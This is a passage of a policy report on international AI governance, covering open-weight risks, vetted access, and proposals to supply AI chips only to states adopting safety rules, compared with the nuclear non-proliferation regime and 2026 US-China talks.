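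They also argue that a regulator should count only the danger that open weights add to the danger already posed by search engines and other models. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues took this approach in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and found that existing studies were too weak to measure this added danger for most kinds of misuse. In July 2024 the US telecommunications agency, NTIA, decided that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

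Both judgements predate models that can find serious software flaws by themselves. Mistakes are also much harder to correct once a model's weights are public. When Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier within weeks and applied it to every user at once. A developer that had published the weights could have released an improved version, but people who wanted the old one would have kept it.

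### Who watches the gatekeepers

Vetted access gives a few companies the power to decide which hospitals, banks and governments get the best defences first. Anthropic's partners in Glasswing are mostly large organisations, but a small software firm may be just as exposed to attack. Anthropic's decision to cut off OpenAI shows that a developer can use the same power against a competitor.

Government control moves this power to officials, who may also misuse it. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly naming only one party's national committee as a "trusted partner" before an election, or holding back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened. But the framework is secret, and the government was fighting Anthropic in court when it ordered the company to withdraw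 its models, so outsiders had no good way to tell a safety decision from a political one.

Both the think tank and Anthropic would keep the government's power to stop a release. In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic supported blocking unsafe models through a process set out in law, with clear rules based on technical facts. The think tank would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but would require public disclosure, let the developer challenge the decision in court and give Congress a way to overturn it.

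## Proposals to supply chips only to states that adopt safety rules

Several researchers have proposed making a country's supply of AI chips depend on its safety laws. If its government regulated the AI developers on its territory, companies there could buy chips from the states that make them. The proposals draw on the Cold War nuclear bargain, in which states accepted inspections in exchange for help with civilian reactors. No government is known to have offered another country chips on these terms.

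### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club of states led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would hold frontier AI developers to common safety standards, share the benefits of safe AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep chips and cloud compute from non-members. O'Keefe previously worked at OpenAI.

The standards would cover only risks of global catastrophe. Developers would test frontier models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, and each country would decide how to treat models without them. An international body would write the standards, but members would put them into their own laws, because O'Keefe doubts that states would let an outside regulator run their AI industries. The body's experts would inspect members, who would also review one another. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would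 cut it off from frontier hardware and software.

O'Keefe expects the Chips for Peace scheme to resemble COCOM at first, the committee through which Western states coordinated export controls against the communist bloc. But Chips for Peace would admit most states willing to accept its terms, whereas COCOM gave the countries it targeted no rules they could adopt to get the goods.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

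*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose regulators enforce minimum safety standards. The regulators would deal with the companies. The Financial Action Task Force similarly assesses how well countries fight money laundering but does not supervise their banks. Developers could then keep their secrets from foreign inspectors, and a small state could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.

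Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting chips to those countries. The import ban would give members leverage over a country that makes its own chips, since it could still lose foreign customers. But a customs officer cannot tell by looking at a car whether AI from an uncertified country helped design it, so the ban would depend heavily on exporters' statements.

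States usually have reason to leave costly enforcement to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading freely with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. Members could then avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together.

The plan does not cover AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes. A government could therefore move a risky project into a military programme and keep its certificate. O'Keefe sees a similar weakness in his own plan, because states may regulate themselves less strictly than they regulate companies.

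### The draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers fear that superintelligence, AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They describe the paper's numbers as best guesses.

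| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it first, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's safety law. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times as many operations as the draft would allow. People could keep using such models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations.

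Members would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for a banned run. Members would update their chip registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips.

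Members could normally sell chips to each other, but sales to outsiders would face a presumption of denial. Selling chipmaking equipment, even to another member, would need the consent of both the United States and China, the first members of the executive council. Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly because chips last a few years, while a factory could keep supplying a country with chips long after that country left the agreement.

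A developer would gain less from joining the agreement than from joining Chips for Peace. A member country could own chips and run existing models on them, but nobody could use them to train a more powerful general-purpose model. The main reason to join would have to be fear of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### What the nuclear bargain required

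In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. The treaty recognised five states as nuclear powers and committed them to negotiate on disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, which exporters could supply only under inspection.

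The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and the IAEA monitors more than 700 facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. The agency uses over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals to detect whether anyone has moved material or equipment.

South Korea shows how a threat to withhold supplies can work. In the early 1970s it began a secret nuclear weapons programme and arranged to buy a French plant that could have extracted plutonium. It also wanted a Canadian power reactor and American loans for its nuclear industry, and both countries pressed it to stop. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and gave up the French plant the following year. But it also relied on American troops for protection, so it had more to lose than nuclear supplies.

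North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, when the Soviet Union was offering it reactors on that condition. In 1992 inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Foreign suppliers could not stop it by refusing to sell, because it had its own uranium and a working reactor.

### How chips differ from uranium

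AI chips have many civilian uses, whereas the highly enriched uranium used in nuclear bombs has few. Refusing to sell chips would therefore do more harm to ordinary businesses, and cost the seller more, than refusing to sell the uranium.

The amount of uranium needed for a bomb also changes little. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as its yardstick. By contrast, the compute needed to reach a given AI ability has fallen about threefold each year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² operations could match one of 10²⁴ today, and the 16 unmonitored H100s could complete the smaller run in a week.

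That is why the draft agreement also bans research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Inspectors would interview them and rely on whistleblowers, but research ideas are much easier to hide than the centrifuges that nuclear inspectors look for.

Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, but a chip shows no outward sign of what it has computed. They would have to monitor the chip while it ran, or rely on controls built into the hardware. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to search for hidden violations too, as they do for nuclear weapons programmes.

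Supplying chips also gives a seller less lasting influence than supplying reactor fuel. A typical power reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, while a chip runs for years without anything from its maker. However, advanced chips come from very few factories, whereas many countries have uranium deposits.

### Why a state would join and stay

A state has reason to join if access to chips, minus the burden of the safety rules, is worth more to it than its best alternative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that access is worth 100, the burden of the rules is 30 and the alternative is worth 60. Joining is then worth 70, only 10 more than the alternative. A slightly better rival supplier or slightly stricter rules would remove that advantage.

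Benefit-sharing could widen the margin if members can withdraw the benefit when a state leaves. Suppose they give the state something worth 20, raising the value of membership to 90. If the gift is hosted access to a model, they can withdraw it, and the state loses 30 by leaving. If it is a stock of chips that the state can keep, the state leaves with 80 and loses only 10, as it would have without the gift.

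O'Keefe warns that a state might defect and keep the shared chips or model weights. His examples of benefits include subsidised access to models, reserved computing capacity, help with building local expertise, and cash. Hosted access and reserved capacity are the easiest to withdraw, but they leave the recipient dependent on the countries that control the servers, so a government that wants its own AI may find them unattractive.

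### Which states must join first

The club could deny chips to outsiders only if the states that control the supply chain took part. O'Keefe says the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90% of the chain's value. The essential members would be the United States for chip design, Taiwan for manufacturing, the Netherlands for lithography and South Korea for memory. Japan makes other important equipment. Trager and colleagues also consider starting with a small group, partly because its existence might push other states towards a broader agreement.

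Taiwan poses a legal difficulty because few states recognise it and China claims it. It is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories.

If one of these states defected, the effect would depend on what it made. The Netherlands could sell lithography machines to outsiders, but the buyers would need years to build factories and learn to run them. South Korea could do damage much sooner, because its companies make advanced chips and most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. After a South Korean defection, the remaining members would have trouble making enough AI chips for themselves. They could retaliate by withholding machine parts and design software, which would gradually hurt Korean production, but both sides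 would suffer in the meantime.

It would be even worse if Taiwan left. Chip-making states are therefore hard to punish, so the club would have to keep them in by making membership worth more to them than sales to outsiders.

### Cutting off a large buyer

A threat to cut off chip supplies is more believable against a small country than a large one, because suppliers would lose fewer sales. Under Trager and colleagues' plan, a chip-making state that kept supplying a country that broke the rules would lose its own certificate and much of its trade with the other members. It would have a commercial reason to enforce the rules only if that trade was worth more than its sales to the rule-breaker.

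The club could discipline most of its members by cutting off their chips, but probably not the United States, whose developers lead the field. American companies hold most of the world's AI compute, so a chip-making state that cut off American customers would lose most of its market. Taiwan also relies on the United States for weapons and may need its help in a war.

Suppliers can waive their rules for a country they want to work with, as they did for India. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes. Exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their rules. In 2008 the group exempted India, as the United States had urged, although India had kept its weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI club might likewise make exceptions for a valuable ally, or keep certifying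 it after its regulators had stopped enforcing the safety rules.

### Fairness and trade advantage

A country with no chip factories or frontier developers would have little influence over the rules that decided whether it could buy chips. Trager and colleagues accept that some countries lack a meaningful say in AI, though all have a stake in it. They would give such countries seats on the organisation's board, and O'Keefe proposes that likely recipients lead the design of benefit-sharing. Other states would have much less influence under the draft superintelligence agreement, because the United States and China would each hold a veto and could decide whom to add to the council.

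Pakistan's foreign minister raised this objection at the UN Security Council in September 2026, warning that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The nuclear precedent will not reassure such countries. O'Keefe notes that many in the Global South think the IAEA's benefit-sharing programmes have fallen short of their promises.

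Governments could also use safety rules as a pretext for protecting domestic companies. A government could write a test that its own developers already pass, or use an import ban to keep out a cheaper rival. The commercial terms of American chip sales to China give other countries reason to be suspicious. Roytburg points out that a few rich companies could most easily afford extensive testing and verification. OpenAI and Anthropic, two likely beneficiaries, have called for such measures.

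Published criteria and a right of appeal would make abuse harder. Limiting the rules to catastrophic risks, as O'Keefe proposes, would also help, since a narrow standard gives officials fewer excuses to exclude a competitor. The basic inequality would remain, because the states with chip factories could still refuse to sell after losing an appeal.

### China as a rival supplier

Countries that dislike the club's terms may turn to China. It already gives away capable open-weight models, and in July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, including Pakistan but no major Western democracy. China cannot yet make enough advanced chips to replace American ones abroad, but a country that mainly wants to run existing models needs far fewer chips than one that wants to train its own.

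O'Keefe accepts that Chips for Peace would be "seriously weakened" if China built an independent chip industry and stayed out. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by making China a founder. They estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries alone might hold for a couple of years before another country reached the frontier.

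As a founder with its own chip industry, China would have less to fear from a chip embargo and would need another reason to accept the rules. It might want protection from a dangerous American model, or access to better chips. Roytburg reports that looser American chip controls were one of Xi Jinping's main requests before his September 2026 visit to Washington. But *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that the chips the United States had already licensed for China were still not reaching it that month. China may value an end to the restrictions more than the chips on offer.

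### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule came closest to these proposals in form, because it offered a larger chip quota to countries whose governments gave the United States assurances on matters such as export controls and technology security. The assurances did not cover model testing.

No published statement from the US-China talks of 2026 has linked chips to safety rules. During Trump's visit to China in May, the two presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first round took place in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York.

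After the Washington summit that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two sides, neither of which contains a condition on chips. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

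Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. At the Security Council the next day, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways to verify them. These steps could make it easier to supply chips only to states that adopt safety rules, since a group of countries doing so would need the same means of checking compliance.

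Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on basic safeguards, while EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) found no new agreement on advanced technology. These reports are compatible if the leaders agreed only on a general aim. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent saying afterwards that the leaders also wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how that would work. The United States had tightened its controls on AI chips for Chinese companies just before the meeting, without offering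 to relax them in return for any commitment on safety.
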